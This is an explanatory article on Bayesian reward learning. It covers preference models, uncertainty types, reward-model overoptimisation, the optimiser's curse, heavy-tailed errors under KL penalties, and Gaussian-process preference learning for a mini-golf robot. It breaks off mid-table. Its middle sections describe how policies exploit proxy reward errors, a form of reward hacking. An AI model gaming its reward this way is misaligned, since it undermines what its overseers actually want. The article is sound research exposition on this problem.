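# Bayesian uncertainty in reward learning: choosing informative queries and avoiding confident pursuit of a wrong objective

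## Learned rewards and what it means to be uncertain about them

Bayesian reward learning methods use people's feedback to infer what they want. Most systems that learn from feedback produce one best estimate of the objective. A Bayesian method instead assigns a probability to each candidate objective and revises those probabilities as evidence comes in. Researchers use the probabilities to choose which question to ask a person next and to keep a system from pursuing an objective that the feedback supports only weakly. The early methods, from the 2000s, ran on small problems, but the same ideas now apply to the large language models behind chatbots.

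A reward function is a rule that gives each behaviour or answer a number, with higher numbers for better ones. The true reward is the reward function that captures what the person wants, and no system observes it directly. A reward model is a learned estimate of the true reward. A policy is the rule a system uses to choose its actions or answers. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm adjusts the policy by trial and error to collect more reward, so what the system learns to do depends on where the reward function came from.

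### Why objectives come from comparisons

A programmer can use the score as the reward in a video game, but rewards for household tasks are harder to write. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. A hand-written reward for either would have to be a formula over the robot's sensor readings, and a simple formula that roughly fits the task will often reward behaviour that nobody wanted. The paper instead uses comparison queries, in which a person watches two video clips of the system's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and says which is better. People typically answered in three to five seconds. They found comparisons easier to give than numerical scores in some of the tasks, and the system learned as much from comparisons as from scores.

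This difficulty is greater for language models. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert calls it effectively impossible to capture complex human values in a single reward function, and observes that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in a survey with the same title, give an example from PRISM, a dataset with 1,500 participants in 75 countries. Asked who the South African president is, one model answered Jacob Zuma. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the participant preferred that answer.

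As Lambert points out, a preference of this kind shows only that a person chose one answer over another, and both may be wrong. For mathematics and code, a program can often check the answer directly, and developers then train on the result. Liu and colleagues regard such checks as a complement to human feedback because the checks do not cover helpfulness, tone or safety.

### From a reward to a choice

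To learn from comparisons, a system needs an assumption about how a person's choices depend on the true reward. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two answers, then

P(person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

If two options have equal rewards, a person has a 50% chance of choosing either one. A reward gap of 1 gives a 73% chance of choosing the better option, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Under this model, people make mistakes mostly when the options are close in reward.

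The main alternative is older. The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927 that a person perceives the strength of each item with some error and picks whichever looks stronger, an account that *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) sets out. If the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviations s(A) and s(B), the result is the probit model:

P(person prefers A to B) = Φ((r(A) − r(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²)),

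where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Benavoli and Azzimonti (2024), in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes*, derive both models from one idea, a hidden utility plus noise. Normal noise leads to the probit, and noise from the Gumbel distribution, which is slightly lopsided, leads to Bradley–Terry.

*Bayesian Optimization with Preference Exploration using a Monotonic Neural Network Ensemble* (2025) shows that the two curves nearly coincide in practice once their scales are matched, so people tend to choose between them for convenience. *Scalable Bayesian Preference Learning for Crowds* (2019) uses the probit because it can be averaged exactly over normally distributed uncertainty about the rewards. Work on language models mostly uses Bradley–Terry.

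Both formulas contain only the difference between two rewards, so adding 100 to every reward changes no prediction, and comparisons can never reveal where zero lies. Multiplying every reward by 10 keeps the ranking but turns a gap of 0.3, which gives a 57% preference for the better option, into a gap of 3, which gives 95%. The scale therefore reflects how reliable the person is. Many researchers make this explicit by multiplying the gap by a factor β, which is large for someone who almost always picks the better option and small for someone close to guessing. Liu and colleagues note that this approach is limited because the same annotator may be reliable on some kinds of question and much less so on others.

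The models are also wrong in known ways. Bradley–Terry implies that someone who tends to prefer A to B and B to C will tend to prefer A to C, but *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports that real preferences violate this. It also implies that errors become very rare when the reward gap is large, but people misclick even when the answer is obvious. Christiano and colleagues accounted for misclicks by assuming that 10% of answers are random.

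### What developers do with a reward model

The standard way to train a language model on comparisons is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first train the model to imitate good human-written answers. They then collect comparisons and fit a reward model by maximum likelihood, choosing the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model's policy to score well on the reward model.

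That last step includes a brake. The algorithm maximises the average reward minus τ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from that of a reference policy, usually the model from the first stage. The best policy for this objective has a simple form, which Liu and colleagues give:

π(answer) ∝ π_ref(answer) × exp(reward / τ).

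Raising an answer's reward by τ multiplies its weight by about 2.7, so the smaller τ is, the further the reward model can move the policy from where it started. The KL penalty doesn't depend on how much evidence supports a score. Two answers with the same reward and the same reference probability get the same weight, even if one resembles thousands of training examples and the other resembles none.

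Best-of-N sampling draws N answers to a question and returns the one with the highest score on the reward model, without changing the policy. With either method, optimising too far against an imperfect reward model can lower the true reward, a problem called overoptimisation.

### Bayes' rule over reward functions

Maximum likelihood returns one reward function and discards the rest, including those that explain the data almost as well. Bayes' rule keeps them all. For a reward function r and a set of answers D,

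P(r | D) ∝ P(D | r) × P(r).

The left-hand side is the posterior. P(D | r) is the likelihood, the probability that a person whose true reward is r would have given those answers. A choice model gives this probability directly. If the answers are independent, it is the product of one Bradley–Terry or probit term per comparison. The last factor is the prior, the probability of r before any feedback.

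In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir applied the rule to a related problem, in which the evidence is an expert's behaviour. Their opening example shows why a single estimate of the reward is not enough. An expert in a tiny world keeps returning to a state from which it moves at random to one of three others. A high reward in any one of the three would explain this behaviour, so the behaviour can't show which explanation is right. They also compared priors. A uniform prior suits someone who knows nothing about the rewards, while a prior concentrated near zero suits a world in which most states hardly matter. They warn that when the posterior has several separate peaks, its mean represents it better than its highest peak does.

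How much one answer changes the posterior depends on how often the likelihood assumes people make mistakes. Suppose one option is better than another by 6 under the true reward, and the person misclicks. Plain Bradley–Terry gives that answer a probability of 0.25%, so the misclick multiplies the odds of a rival reward function with the opposite ranking and the same gap, relative to the true one, by about 400. If the model allows for 10% random answers, the factor falls to about 18. A system that underestimates human error can therefore become confidently wrong after one misclick, even if it computes the posterior correctly.

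Nobody can compute the posterior exactly for a neural network with billions of weights, so much of the research in this field is about how to approximate it.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

A system can predict a 50% chance that a person will prefer answer A to answer B in two quite different situations.

In one case, A and B are equally good summaries of the same article. Every plausible reward function scores them alike, and the person chooses between them at random. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which is noise in the answers, and more feedback does not remove it.

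In the other, A and B are replies to a legal question, and the feedback so far contains no legal questions. Half of the posterior lies on reward functions under which the person would choose A 99% of the time, and half on reward functions under which they would choose B 99% of the time. This uncertainty is epistemic, meaning it comes from a lack of data, and one answer from the person would nearly resolve it.

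*RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating uncertainty in reward models, gives the standard way to separate the two:

total entropy = information that the answer carries about the reward function + average entropy of the answer once the reward function is known.

The first term measures epistemic uncertainty and the second measures aleatoric uncertainty. In both situations above, the total entropy is 1 bit. For the summaries, all of it is aleatoric. For the legal replies, about 0.92 bits are epistemic and about 0.08 are aleatoric. The first term is also the question's information gain, which a robot learning mini-golf will later use to decide what to ask.

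The Bradley–Terry model puts all the noise in the person's choice, so any uncertainty about the reward itself is epistemic. Some reward models instead output a mean and a variance for each answer. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a survey of uncertainty in language models, treats that variance as aleatoric, a measure of ambiguity in the human data, and contrasts it with a posterior over the network's weights, which captures epistemic uncertainty. People call both kinds of system uncertainty-aware, but only the epistemic estimate should shrink as labels accumulate, so only that estimate is a sound guide to where labels are missing.

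The boundary also depends on what the system can observe. *JUCAL* (2026) points out that noise can stop being noise when someone measures more. Suppose half of the raters like short answers and half like long ones. A system that records who is answering can learn both tastes. Without that record, the disagreement looks random however many ratings the system collects. Such splits are realistic, since *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) finds that repeated human ratings of the same item often fall into separate clusters or opposite poles instead of scattering around one average, as simple noise would.

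*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) proposes dropping the distinction between the two kinds of uncertainty because the terms have taken on too many meanings. It instead starts from a decision and its associated loss, and measures uncertainty by its effect on that decision. The distinction is still useful in reward learning because it indicates whether asking again can help. But judging whether asking is worth the effort also requires considering the decision at stake.

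### When uncertainty changes a decision

A delivery robot can take a safe route, worth 1, or a shortcut. Its posterior contains two reward functions. Under the first, which has probability 0.9, the shortcut is worth 2. Under the second, which has probability 0.1, the shortcut is worth −5, perhaps because it crosses a garden that somebody cares about. The table shows what four kinds of agent do, and what happens when the −5 is changed to −20.

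| Agent | Bad case is −5 | Bad case is −20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uses only the likeliest reward function | Shortcut, expects 2 | Shortcut, expects 2 |
| Uses the posterior mean | Shortcut, expects 1.3 | Safe route, expects 1 |
| Maximises the worst case | Safe route, expects 1 | Safe route, expects 1 |
| Can ask first, at no cost | Expects 1.9 | Expects 1.9 |

The first agent is overconfident in both columns. Under the full posterior, its choice is worth an average of 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 5 = 1.3 in the first column and −0.2 in the second, but the agent predicts 2 however bad the bad case is. The posterior-mean agent takes the bad case into account and switches to the safe route once that case is below −8.

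That agent still ignores the spread of its posterior. It would behave the same way if the gamble were replaced by a shortcut certain to be worth 1.3. Ramachandran and Amir proved the general result that the policy with the highest expected reward over the whole posterior is the best policy for the posterior mean. For a given policy, the expected total reward is a weighted sum of the states' rewards, and the weights depend on the policy and the environment but not on the reward function. Averaging that sum over the posterior therefore gives the same total as using each state's average reward, so the spread doesn't affect which policy is best.

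The same argument covers RLHF with a KL penalty, because the penalty does not involve the reward. It also bears on ensembles, which are sets of separately trained reward models whose disagreement is used to estimate epistemic uncertainty. Averaging their scores may give a better mean, but a policy that maximises the average does not use the disagreement. Liu and colleagues describe using it by subtracting a multiple of the uncertainty from each score.

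An agent's uncertainty about its reward affects its behaviour only if the agent is averse to risk, can ask questions, or can defer to someone who knows more. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) names risk aversion and asking questions as the benefits of leaving a robot uncertain about its reward.

Risk aversion is the simplest to add. The shortcut's standard deviation is 2.1, so an agent that subtracts one seventh of a standard deviation from the mean is indifferent between the routes, and with any larger deduction it takes the safe one. Maximising the worst case is the extreme version. It can give up a lot of expected reward, since the agent would refuse the shortcut even if the chance of harm were one in a million. Comparisons also do not fix the zero point of a reward function, so the worst case across several reward functions has no clear meaning until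 they are measured against a common reference. Here that reference is the safe route, which has a value of 1 under both. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists comparison with a baseline among the ways to plan cautiously.

Asking does better than caution in this example. If the answer is truthful, the robot takes the shortcut in the good case and the safe route in the bad one, for an expected reward of 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.9. When the bad case is −5, the answer is worth up to 0.6, and the robot should not ask if the delay or annoyance outweighs that. When the bad case is −20, the answer is worth up to 0.9, because without it the robot would always take the safe route.

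These figures are upper limits, because real answers are noisy. Suppose the person compares the two routes and answers according to Bradley–Terry, and the shortcut is worth −5 in the bad case. An answer favoring the safe route raises the probability of the bad case from 10% to only 29%, since a person for whom the shortcut is slightly better would still choose the safe route 27% of the time. That is still enough to make the robot switch to the safe route, which is usually the wrong choice. Averaged over both possible answers, the robot's expected reward is about 1.66, and the question is worth 0.36.

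Deferring is much like asking, except that the person speaks up only when something is about to go wrong. A robot that heads for the shortcut but lets the person stop it also averages 1.9, as long as the safe route is still open after it stops and the person knows which reward function is true.

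## Why maximising one estimated reward goes wrong

Before 2022, researchers had often seen policies overoptimise a reward model, but collecting enough human judgements to measure the effect carefully was too expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human judges with a large reward model, called the gold reward model, and treated its scores as the true reward. They could then score any answer without collecting more human judgements.

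### The gold reward experiment

The gold model had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers to written instructions, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as better. Gao and colleagues kept 10% of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train smaller reward models, called proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, using best-of-N sampling in some runs and reinforcement learning in others. They did not use the gold scores in this optimisation. For the comparison afterwards, they set the starting policy's average score to 0 and the standard deviation of the gold scores to 1.

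At first both scores rose. As the optimisation continued, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score levelled off and then fell.

One question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, the one with the highest score from a small proxy was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Among 100, the top answer was a sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, the top answer was about a pothole, and its gold score was back up to 0.55. Gold scores are erratic like this on single questions, and the smooth rise and fall appears only in the average over many of them.

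Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. For best-of-N the divergence is ln N − (N − 1)/N, which is 1.4 for 10 answers, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10 for 60,000. (The unit is the nat, the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit.) Two formulas fitted the average gold score R:

best-of-N: R(d) = d(α − βd)

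reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. Under the best-of-N formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. The reinforcement learning curve falls more slowly, returning to its starting level at about 2.7 times the peak distance, or 7.4 times the divergence. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000. They had less confidence in the reinforcement learning formula close to the starting policy, where its slope is infinite.

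Larger proxies reached higher peak gold scores. β fell smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of proxy size, while for reinforcement learning a single value of α fitted every size. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons; below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons made no difference, whereas training once on 8,000 different ones improved the gold score substantially. This is what one would expect if the errors came from missing information.

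Two other results were less expected. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. The KL penalty only made the policy stop moving sooner, as ending training early would have done, and didn't raise the gold score attainable at a given divergence. The researchers warned that this last result might depend on their training settings.

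The gold model also limits the experiment. Its labels are correct by definition, so the experiment measures only the gap between a proxy and the labels it is trained on. With human labels, there would also be a gap between the labels and what people want.

### What later measurements added

Some newer methods train a policy directly on comparisons, without fitting a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that these methods overoptimise too. It used win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of a gold score, and the 2022 formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic curve.

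Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) looked for one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion and up to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy they took the highest gold score that any N up to 8,192 could reach. This peak grew in line with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, that curve explained 99.2% of the variation, against 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M itself. A curve in ln M explained 99.0%, so the evidence that growth is very slow is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. The pattern held when the researchers added enough random error to flip a third of the labels.

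Their theory puts an upper limit on the gain in true reward:

gain ≤ σ √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true reward across answers, K is the maximum KL divergence allowed for the policy, and p is the share of all answers relevant to a given question. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. Once K passes roughly ln(pM), moving the policy further cannot raise the limit but still exposes it to the proxy's errors, so Aouad and colleagues recommend increasing K with the logarithm of the amount of data. If p is 1, increasing M from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the data limit by about 40%. They located each peak in their experiment using gold scores, which a developer working with real people doesn't have.

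In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) derived how much true reward a policy loses by optimising a proxy instead. For the best policy under a KL penalty of strength τ, the loss depends on exp(error/τ), where the error is the proxy's score minus the true reward. If the proxy overrates an answer by 2τ, that answer gets 7.4 times the weight it should have relative to an answer scored correctly. Halving τ while the error stays the same raises the factor to 55. They also computed the highest reward any method could reach at each KL divergence. Best-of-N came close to it in summarisation and safety tasks, while three common training methods (PPO, GRPO and DPO) fell well short. That comparison used the same reward for optimising and scoring, so it gives no evidence that best-of-N is safer when the reward is wrong.

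### The optimiser's curse

Aouad and colleagues liken reward optimisation to picking the largest of many random numbers with only noisy information about each. Smith and Winkler (2006) had studied the same kind of choice in decision analysis in *The Optimizer's Curse*, where a firm estimates the value of several projects and picks the one with the highest estimate. They showed that the firm should expect the chosen project to be worth less than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average.

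The proof is short. Let v be an estimate and μ the true value behind it. Let k be the option with the highest estimate, and m the option that is truly best. Then

v(k) − μ(k) ≥ v(k) − μ(m) ≥ v(m) − μ(m).

The first step holds because m has the highest true value, and the second because k has the highest estimate. The last expression is the estimation error of m, a fixed option, which averages zero. The error of the chosen option, k, is never smaller, so its average is at least zero, and above zero whenever the estimates sometimes lead to the wrong choice.

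The overestimate grows with the number of options. Suppose 100 options all have a true value of 0, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate has a 1% chance of exceeding 2.33, so on average one of the 100 will. The highest estimate has a median of 2.46, the value of x at which Φ(x)¹⁰⁰ is one half, and a mean of about 2.5. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* approximates this mean for n options as (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴, which gives 3.2 for 1,000 options. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces the original paper's overestimates of 0.85 for three options and 1.54 for ten.

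When the true values are all equal, the chosen option falls short of its estimate on average, but no other option would have been better. When the true values differ, the curse can also lead to the wrong choice. Smith and Winkler considered three options whose true values are spaced one standard deviation of the noise apart. Picking the highest estimate finds the best option 73% of the time, and the average overestimate is 0.54. The original paper reported 0.22 because of a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler corrected in 2007.

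Errors that all options share do less damage. If a reward model overrates every answer to a question by the same amount, the ranking of the answers doesn't change. The curse comes from errors that differ between options, and with more options, one of those errors is more likely to be large.

### Correcting an estimate for its noise

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior. If the true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and an estimate v has normal noise with variance s², Bayes' rule gives

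posterior mean = v × 1 / (1 + s²).

Noisier estimates shrink further towards the prior mean of 0. In the following example, option A's estimate is higher but much noisier.

| | Estimate | Noise variance | Share kept | Posterior mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Option A | 2 | 3 | 1/4 | 0.5 |
| Option B | 1 | 0.25 | 4/5 | 0.8 |

A system that maximises the raw estimate picks A, and one that maximises the posterior mean picks B. If both estimates were equally noisy, both would shrink by the same factor and A would still rank higher. Correcting for noise therefore changes a decision only when the system uses information about which estimates are noisier. Assuming the same noise for every estimate would make its predictions less extreme without changing its choices.

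The correction removes the expected disappointment because, given all the estimates, the average true value of any option is its posterior mean, even for the option that ranks highest. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) adds that choices based on posterior means are at least as good on average as those based on raw estimates. The noise affects the choice only by moving the posterior mean. As with the delivery robot, the remaining variance, 0.75 for A and 0.2 for B, makes no difference to an agent that simply maximises expected reward.

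The same arithmetic shows how much of a measured improvement is real. If 100 options have true values with variance 1 and their estimates have noise with variance 1, the highest estimate averages 3.5, but the true value of that option averages 1.8. Noise accounts for the rest. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) derives this formula for systems that generate candidate changes to a language model, measure each one and keep the best. It also considers a change that lowers performance by one standard deviation of the measurement noise. Such a change looks like an improvement 16% of the time, and when it does, its measured effect is on average about 1.5 standard deviations too high.

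Gao and colleagues also used the shrinkage formula, to model a proxy that equals the gold reward plus independent noise. In that model the expected gold score is a fixed fraction of the proxy score, so it grows more slowly but never falls as the proxy score rises. The gold scores they measured did fall, so this simple kind of noise cannot be the whole explanation.

### Why optimisation finds the gaps in the data

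A reward model's errors are usually largest where it has the fewest comparisons, so high scores are more likely there. In a variant of the earlier example, 100 options again have a true value of 0, but 90 are familiar, with a noise standard deviation of 0.5, and 10 are unfamiliar, with a noise standard deviation of 2. The highest estimate averages about 3.1 and belongs to an unfamiliar option about 95% of the time. Shrinking with the prior of variance 1 lowers the best unfamiliar estimate from about 3.1 to 0.6 and the best familiar one from 1.2 to 1.0, so a familiar option now usually has the highest estimate.

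Optimisation also changes which answers the policy produces. The proxy learns from answers that the starting policy commonly gives, but best-of-N with N = 1,000 returns the top-scoring 0.1% of answers, which are almost by definition rare in the training data. Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example. If longer answers were better throughout the training data, the proxy may have learned that longer is always better, and optimisation will lengthen answers well past the point where extra length helps. They expected such failures to account for most of the fall in gold score. This would also explain why β shrank as the proxies grew, since larger proxies would extrapolate more reliably.

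Accuracy on test data gives little protection, because the test data usually come from the same source as the training data. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, showed this for programs that assign refugees to cities where they are likely to find work. Published studies had estimated that such programs would raise employment by 22% to 75%. The researchers built a synthetic population in which no assignment could do better than a random one. When they applied the same evaluation method, they got an estimated gain of around 60%. They also proved that the false gain can be arbitrarily large when the model is accurate and well calibrated on past data, and even when separate halves of the data train the model that chooses the policy and the model that evaluates it. The real programs may still work. After seeing the critique,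 one of the original teams established gains with a method that does not rely on a predictive model.

Bastani and colleagues trace part of the problem to regularisation, a technique that pulls a model's estimates towards zero where data are scarce. This resembles the Bayesian correction, but pulling an estimate towards the average helps only if unfamiliar options are average. For a language model they are often worse, because most strings of text that nobody would normally write are bad answers. A reward model that gives these strings an average score therefore overrates them.

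### Heavy-tailed errors and the KL penalty

A KL penalty is meant to prevent this by keeping the policy close to the kind of answers the reward model was trained on. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) showed that whether it can do so depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of an error above t shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of t. The normal and exponential distributions have light tails.

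The proof uses a policy that usually copies the starting policy but occasionally gives an answer whose reward is hugely overestimated. If a fraction 10/t of its answers have errors above t, those errors add at least 10 to the average score. The table gives the KL divergence this requires, in nats, for three error distributions.

| Error above | Share of answers | Heavy tail, probability 1/t² | Exponential tail | Normal tail |
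| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 10% | 0.6 | 9.7 | 500 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 | 9.9 | 5,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 | 10 | 5,000,000 |

With a heavy tail, a policy can achieve the same gain with less KL divergence by exploiting larger errors, and the divergence needed approaches zero as the errors grow. The policy in the last row gives the same answers as before in 99,999 cases out of 100,000, so people get almost nothing from the 10 points. No KL penalty of fixed strength rules such a policy out. With a light tail, the divergence needed cannot fall to zero. If the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1, gaining 10 points requires a KL divergence of at least 50 nats.

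Kwa and colleagues also proved that weakening the penalty raises the true reward without limit if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has a light tail but no upper limit. At least one of these conditions must have failed in Gao's experiment, because the gold scores fell. Independence is the condition most likely to have failed, and Kwa and colleagues say that real reward models seem to violate it.

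They then tested two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. Scores on 16,000 answers from a chat model were roughly normally distributed. Scores on random token strings gave ambiguous evidence about whether the larger model's tails were light. A search for high-scoring text found nothing that would let a policy gain much reward while staying close to the original model. Using the best result in 1% of answers would raise the average score by about 0.02 and add 13 nats of KL divergence. Both models' scores appear to have light tails, which suggests but doesn't prove that their errors do too. Even if the tails are heavy, training might not find the bad policies, and capping the reward removes them.

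Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, connect the tail of the error distribution to the optimiser's curse. For normal errors, the largest of n errors grows like √(ln n), so going from 100 options to 10,000 raises it by a factor of about 1.4. For one of the heavy-tailed families they study, it grows like (ln n)², so the same increase in options raises it about fourfold. They propose replacing the KL penalty with one based on Rényi divergence, a related measure that responds more strongly when a policy makes a very rare answer much more common. In the heavy-tailed column of the table, the Rényi divergence of order 2 stays at about 4.6 in the last two rows while the KL divergence shrinks towards zero. In their experiments, proxy and gold scores stayed closer together with the Rényi penalty than with the KL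 penalty.

### When the Bayesian correction works

The proof that shrinkage removes the disappointment assumes that the true values come from the prior and the errors from the noise model. If a system's noise model gives option A a noise variance of 0.25 when it is really 3, A's posterior mean becomes 1.6 and the system chooses A again. The shape of the noise also matters. With normal noise, the posterior mean rises by a fixed fraction of any increase in the estimate, but if the noise is heavy-tailed, an extreme estimate is more likely to come from a large error than from a high true value. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than that of the true reward, options selected for ever higher scores end up no better on average than options picked at random.

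The prior has to be right too. For the 100 options that were all worth 0, a prior with variance 1 shrinks the highest estimate from 2.5 to 1.25, which is still too high. *Bayesian Selective Inference* (2020) attributes such failures to the prior and not to Bayes' rule, which needs no extra adjustment for selection when the prior is sound. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) reduce the dependence on the prior in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, where they analyse online experiments at Meta and give each experiment its own degree of shrinkage.

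In those experiments, ordinary statistics give a noise variance for every estimate. But a standard reward model outputs a single number for each answer, with no indication of how many comparisons support it, so applying the correction first requires a way to estimate the uncertainty in that number.

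## A robot that learns mini-golf with a Gaussian process

A Gaussian process provides such an estimate. It is a probability distribution over functions that gives a mean and variance for the reward at every point, including points nobody has asked about. In *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020) used a Gaussian process to teach a variant of mini-golf to a Fetch, a mobile robot with an arm.

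The course had eight targets. Each person who taught the robot gave the targets different scores, from 2 to 9. The robot had no information about the scores or the targets' locations. The researchers fixed some of its joints so that only the speed and angle of the shot could vary. The robot then demonstrated pairs of shots, and the person said which in each pair was better.

### What a Gaussian process is

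Each shot has a speed and an angle, so it is a point in a plane, and a reward function gives each point a height. Before any feedback, the heights are unknown, and a Gaussian process treats them as random variables. The rewards for any list of shots follow a multivariate normal distribution, here with mean 0.

The covariances come from the kernel, a function that takes two shots and returns the covariance between their rewards. Bıyık and colleagues used a variant of the radial basis function kernel, which in its basic form is

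k(x, y) = exp(−θd²),

where d is the distance between the two shots in the plane and θ is a positive constant. Every shot is at distance 0 from itself, so each reward has a variance of 1. Two nearly identical shots have a covariance close to 1, so their rewards are almost certainly similar. Two very different shots have a covariance close to 0, so learning the reward of one says almost nothing about the other.

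Suppose the robot somehow learned that one shot has a reward of exactly v. The usual formulas for a normal distribution then give any other shot a mean of kv and a variance of 1 − k², where k is the kernel value for the two shots. With θ = 1 the results are:

| Distance from the known shot | Mean | Variance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | v | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.94v | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.78v | 0.39 |
| 1 | 0.37v | 0.86 |
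| 2 | 0.02v | 1.00 |

The robot can predict the reward well for shots close to the known one without trying them. At a distance of 2, the observation has almost no effect, so the mean and variance are nearly back at their prior values. Unlike standard reward models, a Gaussian process gives a shot a large variance when it has no data on similar shots.

How quickly the variance grows depends on θ. If θ were 0.1, the variance at a distance of 1 would be 0.18 instead of 0.86. If the true reward had narrow peaks, as it might on a course with small targets, a robot with that setting would be confident about shots it had no real evidence on. Chu and Ghahramani (2005), in *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*, set such constants by choosing the values that make the full set of recorded answers most probable.

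### An earlier robot that learned from ratings

The same formulas can allow for the noise in real feedback. *Active Reward Learning* (Daniel, Viering and colleagues, 2014) fitted a Gaussian process to an expert's numerical ratings of a robot's grasps. For a grasp that the expert has rated once, the posterior mean is the rating shrunk towards 0 by Smith and Winkler's formula. For a different grasp, the estimate is that mean multiplied by the kernel value, which shrinks it further towards 0 as the distance from the rated grasp grows.

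The robot learned how to grasp and what counted as a good grasp at the same time. Its policy learner used only the mean reward. The robot asked the expert for a rating only if the standard deviation of its reward estimate was large enough compared with that of the rating noise. When this ratio is small, most of the uncertainty about the next rating is aleatoric, so another rating would add little.

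Daniel and colleagues preferred ratings to comparisons because a comparison of two options carries at most 1 bit of information. They cite psychological experiments in which people could transmit between 1.6 and 3.9 bits when judging a stimulus that varies along one dimension. They also acknowledge that people's ratings of robots are very noisy. Bıyık and colleagues chose comparisons, arguing that people find it hard to put a number on a robot's behaviour.

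### Fitting the process to comparisons

The mini-golf robot closely follows Chu and Ghahramani's earlier method for fitting a Gaussian process to comparisons. N comparisons involve up to 2N different shots. Let f be the list of these shots' unknown rewards and K the matrix of kernel values between pairs of shots. The prior for f is a normal distribution with mean 0 and covariance K.

The likelihood is the probit model, with the same noise standard deviation σ for both shots, so the model divides each reward gap by √2 σ. Since comparisons don't determine where zero lies, Bıyık and colleagues set the reward to 0 at one arbitrary reference point. They replace the kernel k(x, y) with k(x, y) − k(x, ref)k(y, ref), which is the covariance that remains after the robot observes a reward of 0 at that point. The robot therefore starts with the variances in the table above, with the reference point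 in place of the known shot.

Fixing the level this way still allows any ranking of the shots, but it gives a robot choosing informative questions slightly less reason to ask about the reference. Before any feedback, the difference in reward between two shots that are far from each other and from the reference has a variance of 2, while the difference between either shot and the reference has a variance of 1.

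Bayes' rule now gives the logarithm of the posterior, up to a constant:

Σ ln Φ((f(preferred) − f(rejected)) / (√2 σ)) − ½ fᵀK⁻¹f.

The sum runs over the comparisons and is higher for reward functions that agree with the answers. The other term penalises functions that change more abruptly than the kernel makes likely. The Φ terms mean this posterior is no longer a normal distribution, so exact calculations are intractable.

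The robot therefore uses the Laplace approximation, which replaces the posterior with a normal distribution centred on its peak, with a spread set by the curvature there. The peak is easy to find because the problem is convex, as Chu and Ghahramani proved, so a search cannot get stuck on a lower peak. The approximate covariance is (K⁻¹ + W)⁻¹, where K⁻¹ is the precision from the prior and W, which measures how sharply the log-likelihood curves at the peak, is the precision that the answers add.

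For example, a person makes a single comparison between two shots, A and B, that are far from each other and from the reference. In units where the noise on their difference has variance 1 (so √2 σ = 1), f(A) − f(B) has mean 0 and variance 2 before the question. The person prefers A.

| Difference f(A) − f(B) | Mean | Variance |
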